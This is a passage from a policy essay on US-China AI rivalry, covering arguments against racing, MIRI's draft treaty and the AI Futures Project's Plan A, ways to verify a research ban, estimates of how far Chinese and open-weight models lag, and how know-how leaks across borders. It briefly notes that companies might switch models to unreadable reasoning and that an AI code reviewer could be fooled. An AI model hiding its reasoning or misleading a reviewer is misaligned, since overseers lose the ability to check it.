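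| October | Both sides prepare for the November round | China proposes bans and licences for AI exports and starts registration |
| November | Bessent expects an exchange of testing practices; the leaders meet in Shenzhen | The United States further restricts Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips rented abroad |

The November chip restrictions came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which went ahead anyway. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the chip disputes unresolved. Asia Times (2026) had reported in July that Chinese commentators expected Washington to tighten its controls further even as it sought talks, and believed more controls would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient.

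Bessent presents the two policies as compatible. He told CNBC that the agreement on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", and said in the same interview that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. His position roughly matches the policy of sharing safety research while withholding capability research.

This approach has not yet had a difficult test, because nothing agreed so far requires either side to hand over controlled technology, though an exchange of testing practices might. American specialists would need to know whether explaining a test for cyberattack skills to a Chinese colleague required an export licence, and Chinese researchers would need permission to travel. The controls could also have made officials on both sides less willing to propose anything technical, an effect that would be hard to see. Sarah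 Kreps of Cornell University gives a simpler explanation for the limited scope of the talks in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). She says both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but both have declared AI valuable for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

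## The case for limiting dangerous research everywhere by agreement

If the United States and China exchanged safety tests, both could still build more powerful models. Some researchers think those models are the main danger, and want an agreement that slows capability research in every country at once. They oppose one country slowing its rival while hurrying ahead itself.

### Why a state might prefer that nobody races

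Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is in no state's interest, including the likely winner's. For much of the argument, they accept race supporters' beliefs that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, and that rivals are racing too. On that view, each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then the better choice for each country whatever the other does, as withholding was in the earlier calculation about sharing discoveries.

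These scores leave out the damage that a race could do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several dangers, including AI that nobody can control, misuse of AI by whoever controls it, and a war to stop a rival from getting AGI first. Even the winner would face all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that these dangers lower each country's score by 2 points when one country races and by 3 when both do. The American score comes first in each cell.

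| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

Each country should now do what it expects the other to do, whether that is holding back or racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race. But they consider such certainty implausible and think cooperation, and perhaps deterrence, can change what the opponent does.

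The result depends on how dangerous a race is. If a lone racer lost less than 1 point from the added danger, racing would again be the better choice whatever the other country did. A government that thinks AGI is fairly safe therefore has no reason to accept the argument, and even one that accepts it still needs good evidence that its rival has stopped.

### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes the full text of a possible treaty. It proposes a halt, led by the United States and China, that could last for decades. Scher and colleagues want every country to join because if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too, a developer elsewhere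 would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The idea of a worldwide limit on computing is older, and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed one. MIRI's version sets these limits on the training of new models:

- Above 10²⁴ computing operations, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must hand over its code and data for review, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the training in writing.
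- Below 10²², a developer needs no permission.

The upper limit is a hundredth of the figure in China's draft export catalogue and about a quarter of what DeepSeek used to train R1. People could keep using existing models, and officials could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, better AI chips and chip manufacturing, and training methods that would help developers avoid inspection. Officials would ban some of this research and monitor the rest. Governments could not allow anyone to fund, teach or publish banned research. The five researchers' method would probably fall under the ban. An export control would let their company use the method at home, but under MIRI's agreement nobody could use it. The team would also have to report it to a national agency responsible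 for containing accidental discoveries.

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They include it in their proposed agreement because algorithms are steadily improving, by their estimate about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and a developer could build it without breaking the computing limit. If governments kept lowering the limit in response, they would eventually have to monitor home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut computing needs about sevenfold on its own. An approach other than deep learning might need very few chips.

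An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would run the agreement through a technical body. In an emergency, the head of that body could immediately change which research is restricted, for up to 30 days. Each state would punish violators on its own territory. If the Council approved an inspection of a suspected site, the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours.

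Inspections need the Council's unanimous approval, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. A refusal would arouse suspicion, and each country would keep using its own intelligence services, but neither could require the other to let inspectors into a building.

States would normally try diplomacy and sanctions against violators first. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb AI facilities, even in countries that had never joined the agreement. Members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression, but this promise would not bind other countries. Enforcing the agreement against a nuclear-armed state could therefore start the kind of war that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear a race could cause.

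### Plan A and the reply to Amodei

The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, prefers to let development continue slowly. Its *AI 2040* (July 2026) describes how American and Chinese leaders could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, which the group calls Plan A. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, wants the transition to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

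Under Plan A, the two governments would agree on how fast AI may advance and which methods to ban. Developers would immediately publish nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments, so the five researchers' method would reach everyone almost at once. Developers would keep model weights in guarded data centres, where members of the public could buy computing time and run their own tests.

The plan's supplement, *AI 2040 transparency plan*, argues that publication would weaken the race between companies. Researchers can now read much of a model's reasoning because the model writes it in ordinary language. A company might switch to a more efficient form that people can't read, partly because it fears a competitor will do so first. If publication let every competitor copy the change straight away, the company would lose the safety benefit of readable reasoning without gaining a lead.

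The group also describes Plan S, a shutdown much like MIRI's. One of Plan A's authors told a reader that Plan S "might even be better".

In December, the group used this reasoning to answer Amodei, who calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks developers can make AI safe. Lifland welcomes much of Amodei's plan for an American slowdown but calculates that it would gain little time. Amodei suggests that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. The group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying voluntarily would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if it continued throughout. These are middle estimates from very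 uncertain forecasts.

Lifland expects safety work to take far longer than the American lead allows. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate Plan A or Plan S. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

This is a strong argument that American rules alone would provide too little time, if Lifland is right about how long safety work takes. It is weaker evidence that China would agree to limits. If the United States paused, it would lose part of its lead before it knew whether China would agree.

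### How to prove compliance without spreading the method

If a cheap training method is dangerous, the parties should want as few people as possible to learn it. But an American inspector has to read Chinese code to be sure that a Chinese developer isn't using the method, and may learn other valuable methods from that code. Scher and colleagues would stop inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of a training site. They accept that inspections could still leak secrets and that their agreement would give up the American lead.

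*AI 2040 transparency plan* compares three ways to let research continue under joint supervision and gives rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak under each. The guesses come from people who say they are not security experts.

| Arrangement | What leaves the research site | Estimated leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Total transparency | Nearly everything except weights and some data | 67% |
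| Filtered transparency | Approved reports, and researchers who go home | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | No research information; researchers and auditors stay inside | 14% |

Filtering the reports reduces leakage by only 20 percentage points because people remember what they have learned. Confining the researchers works better, but then outsiders can't check whether the auditors are doing their job. The paper recommends total transparency because it treats bad regulation as a greater concern than secret projects.

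Model weights are much easier to contain than research methods. Plan A would limit the data leaving a research site to about one megabyte per second. At that speed, a model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take about 23 days to copy, while a page describing the five researchers' method would take a fraction of a second.

A reader of *AI 2040* proposed almost the opposite arrangement, in which American and Chinese researchers would work in each other's laboratories but only people with security clearances could learn advanced methods. Another reader pointed out that if the two governments learned of a way to run superintelligence on a few chips, each could use it without the other finding out, even if they had kept it from everyone else.

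Because neither secrecy nor publication solves that problem, the parties have to prevent anyone from discovering the method. This is why MIRI would ban the research and Plan A would slow it down.

### Checking a ban on research

Inspectors could trace chips from the few factories that make them. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips because hidden data centres are hard to find.

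Research leaves fewer traces. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half the innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments that used less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. MIRI's agreement would monitor only clusters larger than 16 such chips, so a banned experiment could run entirely on hardware that its owner does not have to declare. Lowering the limit might not help, because Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small.

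Inspectors would have two advantages. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need more chips to find out which are useful. The number of people who can advance frontier AI is also small, probably in the thousands or tens of thousands. Scher describes 28 ways of checking or supporting a ban, including these:

| Method | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
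| Whistleblowers | Secret projects | Someone must know about the project and dare to report it |
| Intelligence and interviews | Suspicious hiring or chip rentals | A small team leaves few traces |
| Automated code review | Banned work at a known developer | The developer may hide code or fool the reviewing AI |
| Review of large training runs | New methods in use | It covers only monitored chips |
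| Review before publication | Accidental release of banned work | A secret project won't submit papers |
| Tests for unexplained gains | Signs of hidden research | Nobody can predict reliably how much a model should improve |

An AI could review code and report only whether it breaks the rules, so inspectors would not have to see the code. They would still have to trust the AI.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) identifies whistleblower protection as an easy first step because it needs no new technology. The American whistleblower programme for securities fraud pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An engineer on a secret government project would face greater risks than a bank employee. MIRI's draft offers asylum to informants and their families, but they would first have to get out of the country.

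Reviewing large training runs would make secret discoveries less useful. A team might find a better method on eight chips, but would normally need a large cluster to build a powerful model with it. Inspectors at a monitored cluster could notice the unfamiliar method. They would miss it if a powerful model needed only a few chips or if a government trained the model in a large hidden data centre.

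Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and expects automated research to make it worse. A secret project now needs expert staff, any of whom might reveal it. Once AI can do the research, the project may need only chips. Waiting for better inspection technology is therefore risky, because the research may become harder to detect in the meantime.

Checking compliance would be easier if companies published all their research, because anyone could look for violations. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, by an employee of the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how hard it is to investigate companies without this openness. METR had to justify its questions in advance, and for months only a small group could discuss all the answers. But the employee expects a more limited system of outside audits, because with full transparency companies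 would lose most of their trade secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead.

### Objections and replies

**Secret programmes.** MIRI expects determined intelligence agencies to notice large projects, but accepts that small ones could escape detection. Scher guesses that criminalising the research would reduce the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. That is more plausible for companies and universities than for a project that a government has ordered. *Additional research for Plan A* also acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about secret projects.

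If an agreement collapsed, its members might be able to race faster than before. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, by the AI Futures Project, reports Tom Davidson's objection that the plan would leave a great deal of "dry tinder", meaning chips that companies could quickly switch to capability research. MIRI's draft has a similar weakness. MIRI considered shutting down existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. It decided to keep the chips because people benefit from running today's models.

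**Loss of benefits.** MIRI's authors reply that their agreement would preserve those models and allow specialised research in areas such as drug discovery. But they admit it would give up other useful abilities, and a stronger general-purpose model might help doctors more than any specialised tool. Plan A would sacrifice fewer of these benefits because the public would keep getting new models, though more slowly.

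**State power over science.** Governments would have to question researchers, track their employment and punish some of them for doing or publishing banned research. Scher warns that officials could use these powers for political repression. MIRI answers that the present course is more dangerous to freedom because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. It suggests narrow powers, international control and transparency as safeguards. This argument should persuade someone who expects superintelligence soon, but the safeguards would do little to protect a scientist whose government ignores legal limits. In the United States, the First Amendment would also make a ban on publication hard to defend.

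Plan A raises a different worry about power. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that transparency only lets countries see what others are doing, and that the strongest countries would still decide what to ban. The same problem is more obvious in MIRI's proposal, because its Council would begin with two members, each of which could veto changes to the rules.

MIRI acknowledges that neither the American nor the Chinese government is ready to accept its agreement. It proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding limits later. The two governments' dialogue on AI has produced no limit on research, so it could at most be an early step of this kind.

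## How fast AI know-how crosses borders despite restrictions

A government that restricts research to protect a national lead assumes that rivals can't quickly learn what its own companies know. Supporters of openness often assume they can. A treaty against dangerous research is also of little use if banned methods spread anyway. Researchers can't directly observe know-how crossing borders, so they measure how many months a Chinese or open-weight model takes to match what the best American model could already do.

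### How far behind the followers are

The research group Epoch AI combines each model's results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, it measured how long it had been since the best American model scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. Through January 2026, the gap averaged seven months and never fell below four. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4.

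Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. Because test scores are uncertain, the researchers recalculated the index many times from randomly redrawn results. They treated an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When they required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the gap was six months. The earlier estimate of seven months used a stricter standard than the four-month one, so the difference between them doesn't show that the gap shrank.

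The most recent comparison, from 3 December, is *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). It measures each open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, at a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had already reached. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

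Kimi's gap was only 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights. A released model doesn't improve, so its lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better one. Epoch AI averages the lag over every day, which therefore gives a larger number than measuring it at release.

Two experts who testified in April 2026 gave similar estimates of how far behind Chinese AI models were. Andrew Lohn told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that they had tended to be about half a year behind (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, 2026). Kyle Chan (2026) of Brookings, who later recommended "selective sharing", told a House committee that they trailed by "several months or more". Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, described Chinese companies to a Senate committee as fast followers but gave no figure. Toner and Lohn both work at CSET, so their testimonies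 are not fully independent.

### Why the estimates differ

One reason is that companies release models at intervals, so the best score rises in jumps. Suppose American models score 330 in January and 340 in July, and a Chinese model scores 335 in October. The Chinese model is three months behind if we count from July, when the Americans passed 335, and nine months behind if we count from January, when they released the last model it beats. A straight line between the American scores reaches 335 in April, which gives a lag of six months. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 prefers a smooth line for this reason in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Raschka counts from the first model to reach the score, which gives the shortest of the three lags.

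The choice of tests probably matters more. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, compared results on 17 benchmarks. Open models were about four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Epoch AI suggests that open developers may tune their models more aggressively to public tests. If so, the private results better indicate what a model can do on unfamiliar work, and the shorter estimates understate how far behind open models are.

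The gap also varies by ability. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index when its weights came out. But Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that the model scored 32.2 percent on a British and American government assessment of cyber skills, while leading American models averaged 76.2 percent.

Two months later, another Chinese company, Z.ai, did much better. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, found that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete cyber exploits by itself. Anthropic had announced the first model with that ability, Mythos Preview, five months before GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a broader set of cyber results and estimates that GLM-5.3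 is six to seven months behind. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China concluded that officials could no longer assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in cybersecurity. The comparison with Mythos Preview supports that conclusion, but only by a month, and Barry's estimate doesn't support it. The committees' stronger point may be that even a six-month lead isn't safe, since six months is a short time to repair the world's software.

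A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much less a model can do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lead lets them handle tasks about 1.7 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). For open models it doubles every 3.9 months, and they would catch up in about eleven months if both trends continued, though trends this short often don't.

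All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, so the true American lead is probably longer than the public one. They also tend to equate "Chinese" with "open-weight", which becomes less accurate as companies such as Alibaba keep their best models closed.

None of these gaps measures how long a secret takes to leak. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that only about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to China since 2022, so a Chinese company that knew every American method would probably still be behind. Until now, companies rather than governments have kept most of these secrets, so the gaps are also poor evidence of what strict state controls could achieve.

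### What each route carries

**Publication** is the fastest route, because anyone can read a paper on the day it appears. Papers describe methods but usually leave out the data and the practical details of a large training run. Less American frontier research now spreads this way because, as Chan testified, companies have pulled back from sharing it. Chinese companies still publish a good deal. DeepSeek described a form of attention, the mechanism that lets a model relate the words of a text to each other, that needs less computation. Z.ai adopted it, and American developers could read the same paper. A US ban on publishing would therefore block little research from the leading American companies, which have mostly stopped publishing already.

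Toner says that researchers frequently carry private methods in their heads to new employers and other countries. There seems to be no public count of such moves, so we can only guess how much know-how spreads this way.

Lohn describes Chinese recruitment programmes that enticed some researchers and others that coerced them. He says American policies that drove foreign researchers away helped China's effort, and he recommends visas to keep them in the United States. Rules that push foreign staff out of American laboratories could therefore spread the knowledge they are meant to contain. If the five researchers' company dismissed their Chinese colleague, that person could take the method to a new job in Beijing.

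Better figures are available for distillation. Toner cites Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. Distillation can supply training data and let a developer shorten or skip some stages of its work, but it can't copy a whole model. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much the Chinese models improved as a result.

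The witnesses and the House committees disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation, the extraction of abilities from American models. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to it. Toner thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up, and Chan told the House that distillation campaigns "do not fully explain" their progress. He pointed to original research that American specialists recognise, and to Chinese researchers' share of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which was as high as half in 2022. He thinks Chinese companies have stayed close through a mix of efficient methods, smuggled chips, computing power abroad and distillation.

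The committees received classified briefings, so they may know of evidence that the witnesses lacked. But GLM-5.3 supports Toner and Chan's view. Z.ai is unlikely to have distilled Mythos Preview on a large scale, because Anthropic had given it only to selected partners. The company could have learned from other American models, including Fable 5 after its release in June, but those had safeguards against cyberattacks. It probably did much of the work itself.

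**Theft** can carry anything that fits in a file, including weights. Toner lists three known cases:

- In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company develops its technology. The public learned of it in July 2024.
- Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, took large amounts of confidential material while working at Google in 2022 and 2023, much of it about AI chips. In January 2026 he became the first person to face conviction on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act.
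- In spring 2026 hackers seized four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American AI companies.

None of the three cases involved a frontier model's weights, and only Ding's has a clear Chinese connection. The true number of thefts could be higher, since a successful thief tries to leave no trace. Soviet spies' success in stealing nuclear secrets is another reason not to conclude much from so few known cases.

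Lohn thinks China had limited motives for theft until recently. Its government blocks American AI services and has discouraged purchases of American chips, partly for fear of depending on them. Withholding a model like Mythos Preview from sale prevents distillation, but it also gives spies a new reason to steal the model, because Chinese officials can't try it any other way.

AI know-how also crosses borders through purchased training data, the only route with a price. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. The estimate doesn't separate out reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks where a model practises and receives a score. These may be the most valuable part, because they reflect decisions about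 which skills to train and how to grade them.

Guancha's *Only 2% of Its Revenue Comes From China, and US Politicians Still Can't Tolerate It* (2026) names four companies, Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing, that supply data to Chinese laboratories as well as to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. A supplier that learns from one customer what good data looks like can apply that knowledge when working for another. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, argues that US officials could stop the sales to China under existing law. This should be the easiest route to close, since the sellers are American companies that keep sales records, and Mercor earned only about 2 percent of its second-quarter revenue in China. If the sales stopped, Chinese laboratories would have to develop their own suppliers.

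### Rediscovery and the spread of reasoning models

A rival can also discover a method independently, and no export control or guard can prevent that. Discovery is much easier once the rival knows there is something to find, as the Corson panel argued in 1982.

Suppose a laboratory has 20 ideas for improving its models, one of which works, and each takes two weeks to test. If it tests them one at a time in random order, it will need 10.5 tests on average, or 21 weeks. Then a competitor's new product shows that the answer involves longer reasoning. If only four of the ideas involve longer reasoning, the average falls to 2.5 tests, or five weeks. The laboratory's managers also no longer have to worry that none of the ideas will work, so they will give the search more people and chips.

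OpenAI gave its rivals such a clue on 12 September 2024, when it released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. It hid their full reasoning and didn't publish the training recipe. The discovery was large. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without such reasoning.

DeepSeek released R1, with its weights and a description of its method, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI released the first o1 models. Raschka also puts R1 130 days behind, so it roughly matched those models. OpenAI was still ahead, because it had released the full o1 in December.

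Two histories of the gap between open and closed models suggest that this one method mattered a lot. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb found that the gap peaked at nearly ten months with DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024. The LessWrong post found that it was smallest around the release of R1 a month later. The two used different tests, so they aren't strictly comparable, but DeepSeek built R1 by adding the method to V3, and that seems to have removed much of the gap.

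R1 is an imperfect example of rediscovery, because DeepSeek may have benefited from training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, as OpenAI has alleged. But those outputs didn't include the models' full reasoning, so DeepSeek probably had to work out most of the training method itself.

The 130 days began when OpenAI released a product, not when its researchers made the discovery. Before the release, its rivals had much less reason to look in the right place. The five researchers' company would therefore protect its method best by also hiding that the method existed. Competitors would start searching if the company halved its prices, but they might not notice for some time if it left prices unchanged and kept the savings. Even then, they could expect to reach the same efficiency through ordinary progress in about eight months, though the company would presumably have made further progress by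 then.

### How long each kind of knowledge can be held

The cases above suggest rough holding times, though nobody has measured them directly.

| Kind of knowledge | How long a leader can probably hold it | How AI-run research might change this |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that a method works | Hardly at all after a product reveals it | Longer, if the developer uses the method internally and sells nothing that reveals it |
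| Training data from outside suppliers | Hardly at all while they sell to both sides | Could become longer if developers' own models replace the suppliers |
| A method that fits in a few sentences | About four months after release, judging by o1 | Perhaps weeks, if AI agents can test many ideas at once |
| Everything needed to match a frontier model | Three to ten months | Fewer months, but each could be worth more |
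| Experience of very large training runs | Possibly years | Much shorter, if agents write it down and someone steals the files |
| Data from a developer's own users | Years, if the users stay | Little change |
| Model weights | Until someone steals or publishes them | No longer, and theft becomes more rewarding |

The entries for years have the weakest support. In Lohn's example from chipmaking, a thief with the designs for the most advanced lithography machine would still struggle to build one, and keeping it running takes decades of experience that only teams of engineers have. Frontier AI may depend on some similar experience, but the industry is too young for anyone to know whether this can hold rivals back for that long. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could gain a lasting technical advantage by training continuously on user feedback,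 which rivals can't get from a paper or a set of weights. Weights can also stay secret for years, but they will be out of date long before then.

AI agents make unwritten know-how particularly vulnerable. Lohn warns that as companies reorganise their work around agents, they record digitally knowledge that used to exist only in employees' heads. A spy might then be able to get it by copying a folder instead of recruiting a whole team.

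Other effects of AI-run research would favour the leader. A developer that needs fewer human researchers has fewer people who can leave with its secrets. It can also benefit from a better model without selling it, by using it to improve the next one. Rivals would then have no released model to distil, and no equivalent of o1 from which to infer what research to pursue. Toner wants companies to disclose how far they have automated their research, so that a runaway feedback loop could not happen in secret. Foreign competitors could also learn from such a disclosure that automation works, though not how to do it.

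Followers would have their own AI agents, which could test the 20 ideas in parallel. But experiments need chips, so the country with more chips could test more ideas.

Faster research would also widen the gap between leader and follower, even if know-how kept crossing borders as fast as it does now. On Mozilla's figures, open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, which means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. If AI-run research cut the doubling time for closed models from 5.5 months to two, the same lag would mean tasks 4.6 times as long.

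## What restrictions do to the pace of research

When a country stops sharing its research abroad, its rival goes without the new ideas for at least a few months. If the rival stops sharing too, the first country also slows down. A government that wants to protect its lead cares mainly about relative pace, meaning how fast its researchers advance compared with the rival's. People who want new medicines from AI, or who fear that AI is advancing too fast, have more reason to care about absolute pace, meaning how fast AI advances overall.

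### Absolute and relative pace

Suppose country A finds 60 useful ideas a year and country B finds 40, with no overlap. If they share everything, each can use all 100. If they share nothing, each can use only its own, so A slows down by 40 percent and B by 60 percent, while A's lead grows by 20 ideas a year.

In practice, rivals often discover the same things. Suppose A still finds 60 ideas and B still finds 40, but both countries independently find 25 of the same ideas. Together they now have 75 different ideas: 35 that only A finds, 15 that only B finds, and 25, a third of the total, that both find.

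| | Ideas A can use | Ideas B can use | Yearly growth in A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duplicates, both share | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| No duplicates, neither shares | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| No duplicates, only B shares | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| A third duplicated, both share | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| A third duplicated, neither shares | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| A third duplicated, only B shares | 75 | 40 | 35 |

When both countries stop sharing, A's lead grows by 20 ideas a year with or without duplicates. But A loses only 20 percent of its usable ideas if there are duplicates, compared with 40 percent if there are none. A does best if it withholds its ideas while B keeps publishing, though B then has a reason to stop.

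In the table, secrets last forever, but Chinese developers have usually caught up within months. Suppose every idea in the first example reaches the other country after eight months. Both countries then go back to gaining 100 ideas a year, but A is always missing B's latest 27 ideas and B is always missing A's latest 40. A's lead stops growing at about 13 ideas, or seven weeks of progress. The restrictions also leave A about three months behind where it would have been with full sharing.

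These sums also treat each country's discoveries as fixed, but researchers use existing ideas to find new ones, so losing B's 40 ideas might reduce the 60 that A finds for itself. Bostrom couldn't determine from theory how much openness speeds up research overall, but economists have measured what happened when war and politics cut scientists off from each other.

### When war closed scientific exchange

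The First World War divided scientists in Germany and its partner countries from those in the Allied countries. Journals from the other side arrived late or not at all, and conferences excluded scientists from the enemy side. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies, so the break lasted until about 1926.

*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) uses papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930 to estimate that the share of citations going to recent work from the opposing camp in World War I fell by about 85 percent. Citations to that camp's prewar work did not fall in the same way. Scientists therefore probably didn't know about the new research, since those who refused to cite the enemy on principle would have stopped citing the old papers too.

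Iaria and colleagues compared scientists who had relied on the best foreign research, such as American biochemists, with scientists who had relied on research from home, such as American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30 percent compared with the biologists'. Scientists cut off from the other camp also produced less work worthy of a Nobel nomination and introduced fewer scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

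The war itself could have caused some of this, but both groups of Americans lived through the same war. Scientists who depended on foreign research did not die at unusual rates, and the results held when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, many of whom had gone to work on weapons.

Scientists who had relied on the top 1 percent of research lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3 or 5 percent. The same pattern probably applies to AI, where a few ideas have mattered far more than the rest. Matching the effect of the transformer, which Google researchers published, would have taken a developer nearly two years of other improvements at the usual rate.

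The 30 percent figure is harder to apply. A biochemist in 1915 had no good substitute for a missing German journal, while a researcher today needs only one copy of a file from anywhere in the world. The study also compares one group of scientists with another, so it doesn't measure how much science as a whole slowed down.

The Second World War provides a test of secrecy inside a country. The US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, about one in every 25 filed, on subjects from radar to synthetic materials. It lifted nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) found that companies hit by many orders moved their patenting into other fields, and that the effect lasted until at least 1960. Some companies stopped patenting for a time. Large companies suffered less, as did those doing research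 for the war effort, which had the government as a customer.

Other inventors also built less on the inventions that had stayed secret longest. ITIF's *Secret Patents Filed in 1945 Were Cited 15 Percent More* (2019) reports a comparison from an earlier version of Gross's study. Patents filed in 1945 were under secrecy orders for less than a year, while those filed in 1940 could be under them for five years. Later inventors cited the 1945 patents 15 percent more often.

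The orders did keep inventions secret, since new technical terms from the titles of the secret patents rarely appeared in other publications until the war ended. Gross found both a cost and a benefit, but did not work out which was larger.

A wartime secrecy order hid an invention from other Americans as well as from the enemy. An export control still lets Americans share research with each other, so it should suppress less follow-on work. Gross's results are therefore a better guide to the effects of classifying AI research than to the effects of export controls. They may also apply to AI companies that keep their own research secret, although a company can still use a secret method in its products.

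### The effects of suspicion between the United States and China

The US Department of Justice ran the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage, from November 2018 to early 2022. Many of its cases concerned researchers who had failed to declare Chinese jobs or money. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, had begun its own investigations a few months before the initiative started.

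Neither campaign stopped anyone from reading or publishing papers, so studies of this period measure what happens when scientists lose foreign colleagues, students and funding while research results stay open.

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 American life scientists who had published with colleagues in China to 78,086 who had published only with colleagues in other foreign countries. After 2018, the number of papers the first group published fell only 2.1 percent relative to the second group, but citations to their work fell about 10 percent. The known NIH investigations had involved just 214 scientists by July 2021, so most of the people whose work suffered had never been under investigation. Several told the researchers that they had become less willing to start projects with anyone in China.

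Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese researchers who had worked closely with Americans to those who had worked closely with Europeans. Those with American partners lost about 6 percent of their citations and 9 percent of their papers in top journals. The best researchers lost the most, especially in fields that Americans dominated. The paper, *Scientific Isolation?*, estimates that Chinese scientists would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 without the break, instead of 60,000. Total Chinese output fell by only about 4 percent, and the long rise of Chinese science continued. The paper notes that another study with a similar design found a considerably smaller effect.

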